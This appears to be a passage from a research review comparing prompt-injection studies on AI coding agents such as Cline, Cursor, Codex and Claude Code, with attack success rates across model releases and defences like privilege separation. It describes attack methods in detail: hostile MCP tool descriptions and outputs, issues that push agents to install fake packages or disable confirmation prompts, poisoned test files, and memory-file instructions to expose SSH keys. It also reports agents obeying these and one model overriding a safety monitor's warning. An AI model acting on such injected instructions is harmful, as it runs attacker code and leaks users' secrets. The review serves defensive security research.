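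In pull request review, a related task, the attacker writes both the code and the description. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to approve or reject pull requests that reversed real security fixes and had misleading descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the hardest to fool, well ahead of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano. However, the test kept only changes that had already fooled Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano, which put those two at a disadvantage.

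Descriptions worked best when they relied on claims the model couldn't check. GLM-5 approved some changes when the description said they had already been approved, but rejected over 80 percent of the same changes when they came with other descriptions.

A stronger reviewer's advantage can also depend on how the attacker presents the code. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code on 208 attacks. With each attack in a single pull request, Haiku 4.5 detected 67 percent and Sonnet 4.6 detected 79 percent. When the researchers split the attacks across several pull requests and mixed in 16 harmless pull requests, the rates were 65 and 66 percent. But Sonnet 4.6 still had an 11-point lead when the researchers combined the malicious changes with harmless code in the same pull requests.

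### Comparing releases with an old attack set

A new release may have a lower ASR than its predecessor on an old attack set because it resists injections better in general, because its developer trained it on similar attacks, or because the attacks were tuned to the older model. The lower ASR is still useful, since real attackers reuse old methods, but it doesn't show that the new release is safer against new ones. In CAISI's tests, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor, but not the attacks written specifically for it.

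An old set of attacks can still reveal a problem. If those attacks insert vulnerable code into a larger share of the new release's correct patches than of the previous release's, the new release has become worse in at least one respect, and better bug fixing can't explain the increase.

None of the three models in the main comparison is the successor of another, so the results don't show whether any developer's models are improving. Testing that would require running a model and its successor in the same scaffold, on the same bugs and against both attack sets. It would also require new attacks, adapted with equal effort to each model.

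## Old and new releases of commercial coding agents compared

In *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on successive models in one release of a commercial coding agent, and on successive releases of an agent with the same model. Their results can therefore show, for several products, whether an improvement came from the model or the scaffold. However, the agents were writing a small game, not repairing software.

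The first version of the study, from September 2025, covered Cline, Cursor, Trae, WindSurf and GitHub Copilot, which work inside a code editor, and Claude Code, which runs from the command line. A 2026 revision added newer releases of all of them except Copilot, which was left out because GitHub had stopped accepting new individual subscribers.

### An attack through a connected tool

Many coding agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard developed by Anthropic, to connect to tools written by other people. The scaffold traditionally puts each connected tool's full description in the model's prompt, as it does for its own tools.

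Liu and colleagues assume that the user has connected a tool from a hostile publisher. The attacker wants the agent to download a script and run it on the user's computer. The tool's description leads the model to call the tool, and the tool's output then presents the harmful command as a setup step. Neither part has to accomplish the attack alone, and the model reads the command only after it has called the tool.

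The user made the same request for a maze game in every attempt. An attempt counted as a success if the agent called its own command-line tool with the attacker's command, whether or not the script could have done any damage. Each combination of agent release and model had up to ten attempts.

Splitting the attack in two made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues put the whole attack in the tool description, it succeeded 90 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the old WindSurf and 60 percent against Grok 4 in the old Cline, but no more than 30 percent against any other combination of old release and model. Attacks they moved into the tool description from AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks never succeeded more than 10 percent of the time, even against the old releases. Anyone testing only with those attacks would have concluded that the old agents were already safe and missed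 the later changes.

### Newer models in the same agent

The new releases of Cline and WindSurf offer the cleanest comparison of models, because each ran with both older and newer ones. These are the ASRs for the two-part attack:

| Developer | Model | New Cline | New WindSurf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
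| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 30% | 70% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 20% | 10% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 100% | not available |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 100% | not available |

The attack success rate fell from 100 percent with Sonnet 4.5 to zero with Sonnet 4.6 in both agents. Ten attempts are enough to establish a difference that large, because if the two models were equally vulnerable, ten successes against one and none against the other would occur by chance less than once in 90,000 experiments.

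The other developers' results are less encouraging. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5 in WindSurf, but in Cline the two differed by only one attempt. The new Gemini and Grok models were as easy to hijack as the old ones. If capability alone determined vulnerability, these series should have moved in the same direction. The differences between developers fit better with the idea that training against injections matters, although Liu and colleagues did not know how any of the models were trained. They say the newest Claude models are more likely to refuse to follow procedures that come from injected text.

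Anthropic's models had not improved steadily up to that point. The first version of the study included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Sonnet 4, in four of the agents:

| Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | 20% | 100% |
| Cursor | 20% | 100% |
| Trae | 50% | 100% |
| Copilot | 80% | 100% |

Sonnet 4 was more vulnerable in every agent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its greater ability to carry out complex tasks, since the attack requires the model to call a tool, interpret the output and then run a command. If they are right, the series shows two opposing effects of newer releases, with Sonnet 4 better able to complete the attacker's task and Sonnet 4.6 no longer accepting it.

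Whether Sonnet 4.5 was more or less vulnerable than Sonnet 4 also depended on the agent. In the old release of Copilot, the ASR fell from 100 percent with Sonnet 4 to 20 percent with Sonnet 4.5. In the new release of WindSurf, the same change of model raised it from 50 to 100 percent.

### The same model in a newer agent

Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 ran in both the old and the new releases of four agents, so any change in these rows comes from the agent or from chance:

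| Agent | Sonnet 4, old release | Sonnet 4, new release | Sonnet 4.5, old release | Sonnet 4.5, new release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| WindSurf | 60% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Cursor | 100% | 10% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Code | 60% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

Updating Cline or WindSurf did not clearly change how often attacks succeeded. Both agents ran with the same five models in the old and new releases, and each agent's average attack success rate was 80 percent in the old release and 84 percent in the new one. Updating Cursor or Claude Code without changing the model stopped most or all of the attacks.

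Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to what they call progressive disclosure. The new releases of Cursor and Claude Code include only the names of the connected tools in the prompt, not their full descriptions. The attack depends on the hostile tool's description to make the model call it. Without that description, the model has no particular reason to call a setup tool when the user has asked for a maze game, so it never receives the output containing the harmful command.

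This explanation fits the pattern, since the two agents that made the change are the ones that improved. But the study compares whole releases of commercial products, without testing this feature separately. Claude Code also checks the individual parts of commands before running them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden defences in products can make it hard to tell what stopped an attack.

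The new Cursor also still showed the model the description sometimes. The version of the attack that relied entirely on the description succeeded in 10 percent of attempts with Sonnet 4.5, which could happen only if the model had read it. An agent that hides tool descriptions until it needs them must still show one eventually for the model to use the tool correctly.

An older defence in Claude Code had failed for a different reason. Before running a command, the agent sent it to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for a safety check. Haiku received only the command, without the misleading text around it, and correctly flagged it as an injection. But the scaffold passed the warning to Sonnet 4.5 only as advice. Sonnet 4.5, which had also received the misleading text, treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command anyway. The check would have worked if the scaffold itself had blocked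 the command.

Rules in the scaffold's prompt also depend on the model following them. Cline and Trae tell the model not to run commands from outside sources without the user's confirmation. In their old releases, the attack succeeded against GPT-5 only 20 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in Cursor, which has no such rule. Against Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack succeeded at least 80 percent of the time in both Cline and Trae.

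### Is the scaffold decisive?

Neither Cline nor WindSurf hid its tool descriptions, yet no attack succeeded in either agent with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7, and only 10 percent succeeded in WindSurf with GPT-5.5. These results contradict Liu and colleagues' own conclusion that hiding tool descriptions is the decisive defence, and that agents without it "remain exposed regardless of the backend" (the model they use).

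Hiding descriptions appears to protect models that are otherwise vulnerable to the attack, including Sonnet 4.5, while the newest Claude models resisted it even in agents that showed them the full descriptions. A user of Cline or WindSurf would have gained a lot of protection by switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, but no measurable protection by switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. For users who stay with Gemini, the agent's design matters more than the model version. In the new Cursor, 30 percent of attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded, compared with 100 percent in Cline, WindSurf and Trae.

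Someone who updated both the agent and the model can't always tell which one helped. In Cursor, the attack success rate for Sonnet 4.5 fell from 100 percent in the old release to 20 percent in the new one, where the rate for Sonnet 4.6 was zero. The total drop can't be divided between the agent and the model, because nobody tested Sonnet 4.6 in the old release. It might have resisted every attack there too, as it did in Cline, and then the new model alone would have been enough.

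The attack failed against all four models that Liu and colleagues tried in the new release of Claude Code, so those results can't answer the question either. In Trae, the agent and the models changed at the same time. The attack success rate rose from 80 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 100 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell from 20 percent with GPT-5 to zero with GPT-5.5.

### How far the results reach

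The samples are tiny. Zero successful attacks in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31 percent. No attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 in either Cline or WindSurf, and these four results are stronger evidence together because they cover up to 40 attempts. If the true rate were the same in all four combinations, its upper limit would be about 9 percent.

Some of the older figures also changed between the two versions of the study. For Claude Code with Sonnet 4, the ASR was 90 percent in the first version and 60 percent in the revision. For Cline with Grok 4, it rose from zero to 100 percent. Different agent builds or repeated attempts might explain these changes, but the changes are still a reason to give little weight to a difference of two or three attempts.

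The study also covers only one request and one family of attacks. An agent building a maze game doesn't need an outside setup tool, so the decision is fairly easy for a careful model. In software repair, by contrast, the agent has to read the issue and act on it. Hiding tool descriptions wouldn't block the stranger's comment in the exchange-rate example, because it reaches the model as part of the bug report. A model that resists this attack may still be vulnerable to others. In the CodeIPI test described earlier, Sonnet 4.6 failed to resist four of 35 injections.

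Liu and colleagues also did not try to make the attack hard to detect. Two programs that scan connected tools for suspicious behaviour flagged it in all six agents. A small model trained to detect injections did too, but it missed the tool's output in Cline. The attack had been public since September 2025, so the newest Claude models' resistance to it may not extend to a version redesigned for them.

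### Separating the reader from the editor

Hiding tool descriptions removes one source of outside text, but a more thorough redesign keeps all outside text away from the model that can change files. Security engineers call this privilege separation, and two groups have tested it on real bugs from SWE-bench Lite.

The basic version, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, uses two models. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't take any action that matters. A privileged model takes those actions but never reads the text or the quarantined model's results. The quarantined model can store a result for the user to read, and ordinary software can copy it to where it is needed.

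This could work for an email assistant that inserts a summary into a document, but it fails for software repair because the privileged model never receives a description of the bug.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, let some information through, but only in forms that are too limited to express an instruction. The permitted types are whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has written in advance. Their repair agent works as follows:

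1. The quarantined agent reads the issue and searches a read-only copy of the repository for the fault.
2. It reports the fault's location as numbers. One number identifies the file by its position in a sorted list of all the files, and the others are line numbers.
3. A short conventional program checks that the report contains only those numbers, then adds fixed limits on the repair and the command for running the tests.
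4. The privileged agent looks up the file, examines the code around those lines, writes a fix and runs the tests. It never sees the issue.

The quarantined agent can also save written evidence, such as an error message, but only a human auditor can read it. An attacker who completely controls the quarantined agent can therefore send only numbers to the privileged agent.

Jacob and colleagues tested a defence against prompt injection with Claude Sonnet 4 in Mini-SWE-Agent on 247 bugs. At the end of each issue, they injected an instruction to abandon the repair and create an unrelated file, and they counted the attack as successful if the final patch contained that file. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 94.3 percent to zero, but the share of bugs fixed fell from 49.7 to 14.6 percent.

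They blame the missing description for the lost repairs. In the exchange-rate library, the privileged agent would learn that certain lines of the date code were wrong, but not that the program crashed on 29 February, so it would have to work out the fault from the code alone. Part of the drop may have another cause, because the defended agent worked on issues containing the injection, while the figure for the undefended agent comes from clean issues.

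### Passing short hints

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows only short plain-language messages between two agents. The Explore Agent reads the issue and the repository. The Safe Agent edits the code and runs commands without seeing the issue. Before each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters.

The Explore Agent can see everything the Safe Agent has done so far, so it only has to supply the information the Safe Agent is missing for its next step, rather than summarise the whole issue. For the exchange-rate bug, it could give the date on which the conversion crashes in an early hint, and later point out that the fix still fails for a particular year.

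Hu and colleagues add two more protections. The first is a detector, a language model with a simple prompt, that checks each hint and blocks it if it looks likely to cause changes unrelated to the bug. The second is a warning in the Safe Agent's instructions that hints are untrusted.

They tested the design with GPT-5.2 in SWE-agent on 232 bugs. Their injections told the agent either to write a secret code to a new file or to delete an existing one. The table puts both studies together:

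| Study | Model | Design | Bugs fixed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary agent | 49.7% | 94.3% |
| Jacob and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Numbers only | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Ordinary agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | No communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Short hints | 62.5% | 0.0% |

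With short hints, the agent fixed about as many bugs as the ordinary agent; the difference between 61.2 and 62.5 percent is only three bugs. The comparison between short hints and numbers is less certain, because the studies used different models, scaffolds and sets of bugs. GPT-5.2 may simply be better at locating bugs from little information.

In the ordinary agents, both models almost always obeyed blunt demands that had nothing to do with the bug, while similarly blunt attacks from AgentDojo hardly ever worked in the commercial agents. One likely reason is that Mini-SWE-Agent receives the issue as the task itself, so the model may treat an instruction there as coming from the user. GPT-5.2 was far more resistant in another test by Hu and colleagues, where the injections were in tool outputs. Across 60 customer-management and finance tasks, only 10 percent of injections succeeded against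 the ordinary agent, and short hints reduced that to 3.3 percent.

A similar approach has worked outside software repair. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that splitting an agent's tools between two agents, without changing the model, stopped all but two of 649 previously successful attacks.

### Attacks designed for the hints

A hint written as a sentence can contain a command, unlike a number, so the Twin Agent design is secure only if short injections rarely work. Hu and colleagues argue that attacks on the strongest recent models tend to be long. In the first version of the commercial-agent study, for example, the successful attack on Claude Code used a 3,454-token tool description and a 532-token output. A 100-character hint is too short for that kind of persuasion.

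Hu and colleagues tested this assumption with an adaptive attack by someone who knows how the defence works:

1. An attacker model wrote hints meant to make the Safe Agent carry out the harmful action, and revised them for up to 100 rounds using the Safe Agent's responses. This produced 20 hints. None of them worked when the Safe Agent received it for a single step.
2. The researchers added text to the bug report that made the Explore Agent copy a chosen hint word for word. This worked every time.
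3. They combined the two and let the agents work through all 232 bugs.

The combined attack succeeded in 11 cases, or 4.7 percent. The Safe Agent could receive a malicious hint more than once in a long run, which gave the attacker more chances than it had in the single-step test. At least one such hint got past the detector in 57 runs. In most of these, the Safe Agent checked the hint against the code and went on to look for the real bug.

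When Hu and colleagues repeated the 11 successful attacks five times each, none of the 55 reruns succeeded. Successful attacks therefore seem to depend more on chance than on particular bugs, so an attacker who can post many issues may still succeed eventually.

The length limit lets developers trade security for usefulness. In smaller tests with limits from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints generally helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks on the Safe Agent succeed more often. At 50 or 100 characters, running two agents cost about twice as much per bug as running one. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that a stronger attack would fail.

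The protection still depends partly on the model. A Safe Agent that easily accepted short injections would be much less secure, so improving the model should make this scaffold safer too. The design that passes only numbers doesn't need the privileged model to recognise an injection. Neither study tested its defence on successive generations of a model.

Neither study tested task-aligned injections, which are harder for both designs to handle. In the exchange-rate example, a false claim that the server check causes the crash fits in 100 characters, and a detector or a cautious Safe Agent would be less likely to notice it than a demand to delete a file. An injection could mislead the privileged agent even if only numbers got through, because they could identify the server check as the location of the bug. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that restricting data types doesn't prevent deception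 by false information. The privileged agent might examine the check and find nothing wrong, but then the agent's own judgement would be protecting the library, not its separation from the other agent.

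## Malicious issues and poisoned repositories in Codex, Cursor and Claude Code

In three studies from July and August 2026, researchers attacked current coding agents, including Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. They hid the attacks in different places: issues, a project's own code and the agent's memory files. Each study included two releases from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. From the older release to the newer one, the attack success rate (ASR) fell in one study, stayed level in another and more than doubled in the third.

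### IssueTrojanBench: unsafe requests in issues

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) turns six real issues from two Python projects into 696 malicious ones. Each is designed to make the agent take one of four kinds of unsafe action. The request for that action may be in the issue itself, a comment on it, a comment in the source code, a linked web page, an attached PDF or the text description of an image.

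In *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, Promptfoo ran every issue in six combinations of agent and model, for a total of 4,176 runs. The agents worked without a person approving their commands, and they carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 runs, or 66.5 percent.

| Model | Codex Desktop | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.8% | 84.8% | not tested |
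| GPT-5.4 | 73.6% | 73.6% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not tested | 41.1% | 41.1% |

These rates come from Daniel Vaughan's blog post *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) and from *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026) by Hyrax, a company that sells code review software. Neither gives a separate figure for GPT-5.4 in Cursor, but it can be calculated from Cursor's average of 66.5 percent. The rates also agree with the total of 2,776, which is twice the sum of the 590, 512 and 286 successful attacks out of 696 that they correspond to.

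GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 are the only successive versions in the study. GPT-5.4 carried out 78 fewer attacks than GPT-5.3 Codex in each agent, a drop of 11 percentage points. But GPT-5.3 Codex was a specialised coding model, so the two models may differ in purpose as well as generation.

The 696 issues are also weaker evidence of the drop than 696 independent tests would be. Translating the malicious request, capitalising it or shrinking its font did not change the results, so many of the issues are effectively copies of one another. Six original issues, four kinds of action and six hiding places allow at most 144 basic combinations. Promptfoo adds that all the runs used the same task prompt.

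The kind of action mattered even more than the model:

| Unsafe action | ASR |
|---|---|
| Install a fake package with a plausible name | 96.6% |
| Change the agent's settings to turn off confirmation prompts | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that contacts the attacker | 59.8% |
| Run a script that overloads the computer | 24.9% |

The average of these four rates is 66.5 percent, which suggests that each kind of action accounts for about a quarter of the issues, or 174. GPT-5.4's entire improvement could have come from refusing fewer than half of the attacks of one kind.

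Sonnet 4.6 was much safer overall, but not against fake packages. The three models installed them 96.6 percent of the time on average. Because all three faced the same issues equally often, Sonnet 4.6 must have installed at least 89.8 percent of the fake packages, even if both GPT models installed every one. In a second post, Daniel Vaughan gives 83.3 percent for Sonnet 4.6, so that figure and the average can't both be right.

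The same post reports that Sonnet 4.6 blocked every hidden script and every attempt to overload the computer. This fits Singh and colleagues' description of a model that selectively blocks high-impact actions. Installing a package is a normal part of fixing a bug, so a request to install one gives the model little reason for suspicion.

### What stopped the other third

The model explicitly refused in 1,160 of the 1,400 runs in which the agents did not carry out the attack. In the other 240, it rejected the request because of its source, which was usually an image description. Singh and colleagues conclude that nearly all the resistance came from the models and that the agents' own defences added little. Spotlighting, which marks outside text as untrusted, also offered little protection.

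Requests in image descriptions succeeded 16.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for the other hiding places. Hyrax credits this to Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 4.6 accounted for only a third of the runs. Even if it rejected every such request, the GPT models must have rejected at least three-quarters of theirs to produce that average. All three models can apparently take the source of a request into account when instructions are unusual there, as they are in image descriptions but not in issues.

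The matching rates in different agents are stronger evidence that the model matters than the count of refusals is. An agent's system prompt could make a model more likely to refuse, and the refusal would still count as the model's. But if the prompts had made much difference, GPT-5.4 would probably have had different rates in Codex Desktop and Cursor.

### CIPR: poisoned code in the repository

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the attack in a project's own code. Their benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), uses 20 real projects in four programming languages. The attacker has added code that sends a system file to an outside server when it runs. This code is in a configuration file when the user asks the agent to set up the project, and in a test file when the user asks it to run the tests, fix a bug or add a feature.

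This is not quite prompt injection, because the planted code can work without influencing the model's decisions. An agent that runs the tests, as the user asked, also runs the attack. The attack fails only if the agent notices the code first or happens not to run it.

An attack counts as successful if a mock server receives the file. GPT-4o separately judges whether the agent warned the user about the planted code. Two people checked a sample of 192 runs and found warnings in 10.4 percent of them, the same overall rate as GPT-4o.

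Each combination of task, wording and settings has about 40 runs, from 20 projects and two ways of planting the code. The table covers plainly worded requests with no added skills or rules. Each cell shows the ASR, with the alert rate in brackets.

| Model and agent | Set up the project | Run the tests | Fix a bug | Add a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 31.0% (33.3%) | 51.3% (10.3%) | 5.0% (2.5%) | 10.0% (0.0%) |
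| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 25.0% (32.5%) | 45.0% (2.5%) | 15.0% (5.0%) | 17.5% (0.0%) |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 17.1% (20.0%) | 11.8% (2.9%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 5.6% (0.0%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 5.6% (38.9%) | 12.5% (7.5%) | 2.6% (0.0%) | 2.6% (2.6%) |

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the ASR fell on the first two tasks and rose on the other two. With about 40 runs per model on each task, none of these changes is large enough to establish a difference. When the agent ran the tests, for example, the attack succeeded in 20 of 39 runs with GPT-5.4 and 18 of 40 with GPT-5.5, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the change ranges from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 16. When the agent added a feature, the ASR rose from 10.0 to 17.5 percent, a difference of three runs.

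Zhu and colleagues also repeated each task with three other wordings, such as a very brief request or one full of typos. Across all four tasks and wordings, attacks succeeded in 145 of 641 runs (22.6 percent) with GPT-5.4 and 147 of 640 (23.0 percent) with GPT-5.5. If the runs were independent, the true change is probably no more than about five points in either direction. The alert rate rose from 10.5 to 12.8 percent, which could also be chance.

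Bug fixing is a possible exception. Across all four wordings, the ASR rose from 4.4 to 10.6 percent (from 7 successful attacks to 17). If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in 20, so finding one among four tasks is not very surprising. The four wordings also reuse the same 20 projects, so the results are not fully independent.

### Why running tests is so risky

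Across the 1,920 runs of the full experiment with GPT-5.4 in Codex, the attack success rate (ASR) was 45.5 percent when the agent's task was to run tests and 8.6 percent when it was to fix bugs. Zhu and colleagues call this a 4.5-fold difference, although their figures give 5.3. Either way, the choice of task affected the ASR far more than the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 did.

Agents were no more likely to open the poisoned file when running tests than when setting up the project. Without added skills or rules, GPT-5.4 opened it in 72 percent of test runs and 86 percent of setup runs. But once it had opened the file, it warned the user in only 11 percent of test runs, compared with 36 percent of setup runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent examines a configuration file for possible problems but treats a test file as a tool for doing the job.

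Agents probably avoided most attacks during bug fixing because they ran fewer of the poisoned tests. The low ASR does not mean that they were more alert, since they warned the user in only 1.3 percent of those runs.

In one pair of runs, for example, the agent received a full request, made 52 tool calls, ran six test commands and triggered the planted code. Given a terse version of the same request, it made 37 tool calls, ran two test commands and stopped before reaching the code. A newer model that tests its repairs more thoroughly could therefore be more exposed to this kind of attack, even if it is no easier to fool.

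Security rules in the agent's instructions raised the alert rate from 10.5 to 14.8 percent but barely changed the attack success rate, which went from 22.6 to 22.3 percent. The agent often issued an alert only after the planted code had run.

### Does the model or the agent matter more?

With the same model, GPT-5.4, attacks during test runs succeeded 51.3 percent of the time in Codex and 11.8 percent in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The OpenCode rate is based on only 34 runs, with 4 successful attacks, because some runs failed for technical reasons. The samples are small but large enough to establish a difference. If the two agents were equally vulnerable, a gap this large would occur less than once in 500 experiments, and the 95 percent interval for the difference is about 20 to 59 percentage points. Across all four wordings, the rates were 44.7 percent in Codex and 13.1 percent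 in OpenCode.

It is less clear that OpenCode made GPT-5.4 more careful. Across all wordings, GPT-5.4 warned the user in only 2.5 percent of test runs in OpenCode, compared with 8.2 percent in Codex. In at least 84 percent of the OpenCode runs, the attack failed without any warning, so the agent may have run less of the code.

Task completion rates would help settle this, but the published figures are unreliable. In one place, Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 completed 36.8 percent of tasks in Codex and 20.6 percent in OpenCode, which would support the idea that OpenCode did less. Elsewhere they give 64.3 percent for the same setting in Codex. They also report that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 completed none of its 610 tasks, which looks like a scoring error. Its overall attack success rate of 6.6 percent was the lowest of the four agent-model pairs without added skills or rules, but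 it's hard to know how much of this was due to resisting the attacks when the completion rate isn't believable.

IssueTrojanBench and CIPR seem to disagree about whether the agent matters, but both results could be true because the papers compared different pairs of agents. Singh and colleagues found no difference for GPT-5.4 between Codex Desktop and Cursor, while Zhu and colleagues found a large difference between Codex and OpenCode.

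The attacks also differ in how they depend on the agent. Once a model accepts a request to install a package, almost any coding agent can run the command. In CIPR, the damage depends on which files the agent runs during the task, which can vary with the tools and working habits that the scaffold gives the model.

The choice of agent can matter even for package installs. Daniel Vaughan cites a study by Bagmar and Saraf in which the same model caught a malicious package in one agent and installed it in another. Earlier experiments with commercial agents and with SWE-bench also found large differences between scaffolds running the same model. IssueTrojanBench found that three particular products added little protection against its attacks, which doesn't rule out that other scaffolds could add more.

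Neither benchmark gives a scaffold much chance to stop an attack, because the agents in both could act without a person's approval, and those in CIPR had permission to perform all operations. Vaughan argues that the command-line version of Codex would have blocked many of the attacks in IssueTrojanBench, because its sandbox cuts off network access by default and protects the agent's settings. Singh and colleagues tested the desktop version, so Vaughan's claim is inferred from the product's design rather than from an experiment. Cutting off the network would also stop the agent from downloading legitimate packages that a repair might need.

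A model's apparent safety can depend as much on the type of attack as on the agent. Sonnet 4.6 installed at least 89.8 percent of the fake packages in IssueTrojanBench, but it resisted every attempt in Cline and WindSurf when a connected tool supplied the malicious command.

### Bad Memory: instructions in trusted files

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in the files an agent uses to remember a project and its user between sessions. It tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The user was a fictional software engineer whose workspace contained a small programming project and some personal finance notes.

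The researchers assumed that the attacker had already changed a memory file. In early trials, they had difficulty getting agents to write malicious text into these files. A developer could still introduce it by copying a ready-made configuration from the internet, as many do.

The attacks had three goals. One instruction told the agent to add code that reads and displays the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. Another told it to install an old version of a package with known security holes. The third told it to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. Each figure is the ASR in ten trials:

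| Attacker's goal | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expose the private key | 30% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Install the insecure package | 0% | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Recommend the card | 40% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Mean | 23.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 30.0% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are older and newer releases in the same series, so comparing them can show a change across generations. Haiku and Opus are different tiers, and Haiku is smaller, cheaper and less capable. The drop from 63.3 to 30.0 percent (the paper's text gives the first figure as 63.4) is therefore mainly a difference between a small model and a large one, and doesn't show whether Anthropic's newer releases are safer.

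The increase between the two GPT models did not extend to the most obviously harmful request, against which GPT-5.5 was safer. The study's later experiments consisted of several sessions, the first of which also used one of the three attacks. Combining all these first sessions gives 40 trials per attack. With the most obviously harmful request, GPT-5.2 exposed the key in eight trials and GPT-5.5 in none.

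In the package attack, GPT-5.5 installed the package in 25 of the 40 first sessions, compared with one for the older GPT-5.2. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.5 accepted the instruction more often. GPT-5.2 treated the instruction as legitimate but usually didn't run the installation. In one case it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, which Codex automatically reads at the start of each session, and told the user to install the package.

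The rest of the increase comes from the instruction to recommend a credit card, which is unrelated to coding. GPT-5.5 recommended the card in 39 of 40 first sessions, and GPT-5.2 in 17. The instruction looks much like a preference the user might have saved, and memory files are partly meant to hold preferences for the model to follow. Opus 4.7 never recommended the card, and in one run it flagged a conflict between the instruction and a workspace rule to give neutral advice about brands.

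The three goals are so different that their average is a poor measure of progress. Without the credit card goal, the means would have been 15 percent for GPT-5.2, 40 percent for GPT-5.5, 90 percent for Haiku 4.5 and 45 percent for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 would then have looked slightly safer than Opus 4.7, instead of twice as vulnerable. The Claude and GPT models also ran in different agents, so even a large difference between them might not come from the models alone.

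The newest models in the study resisted attempts to steal a key but usually installed the insecure package, much as Sonnet 4.6 did with the fake packages in IssueTrojanBench. Opus 4.7 refused in one of the ten single-session trials, when it recognised that the requested version had known vulnerabilities. Such a refusal depends on what the model knows about the package, so refusing would be harder with a fake package that nobody has reported yet.

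### Attacks that outlast a refusal

A planted instruction can remain dangerous after a model has resisted it. Gadgil and colleagues ran three consecutive sessions, with the same attack in the first and last and an unrelated task in the second. They then checked whether the instruction was still in the memory files.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both refused to expose the key every time, so the attack success rate is zero for both. The instruction was still there at the end of all ten sequences with Opus 4.7, but only two of ten with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did more to protect later sessions, often by replacing the instruction with a rule against exposing secrets.

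Against Haiku 4.5, the attack's success rate for exposing the key rose from 60 percent in the first session to 100 percent in the last. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the model became less cautious because a file from the first session already contained the harmful code.

They also point out that people switch to cheaper models as they near their usage limits. A developer could start the day with Opus 4.7, which would refuse to expose the key but leave the instruction in the file, and finish with Haiku 4.5, which would probably obey the instruction.

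## A public attack competition and a benchmark across many models

The studies of Codex, Cursor and Claude Code each tested only three or four models, too few to show whether capability or something else explains the differences. Two larger studies help answer this, and both include coding along with other kinds of work. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. For INFUSE, published in October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran 56 prepared attacks on 19 models.

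### How the competition worked

The security company Gray Swan ran the Arena for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, helped design its 41 scenarios. Fifteen involve coding agents, 18 involve agents with tools such as email or shopping services, and eight involve agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The main results exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

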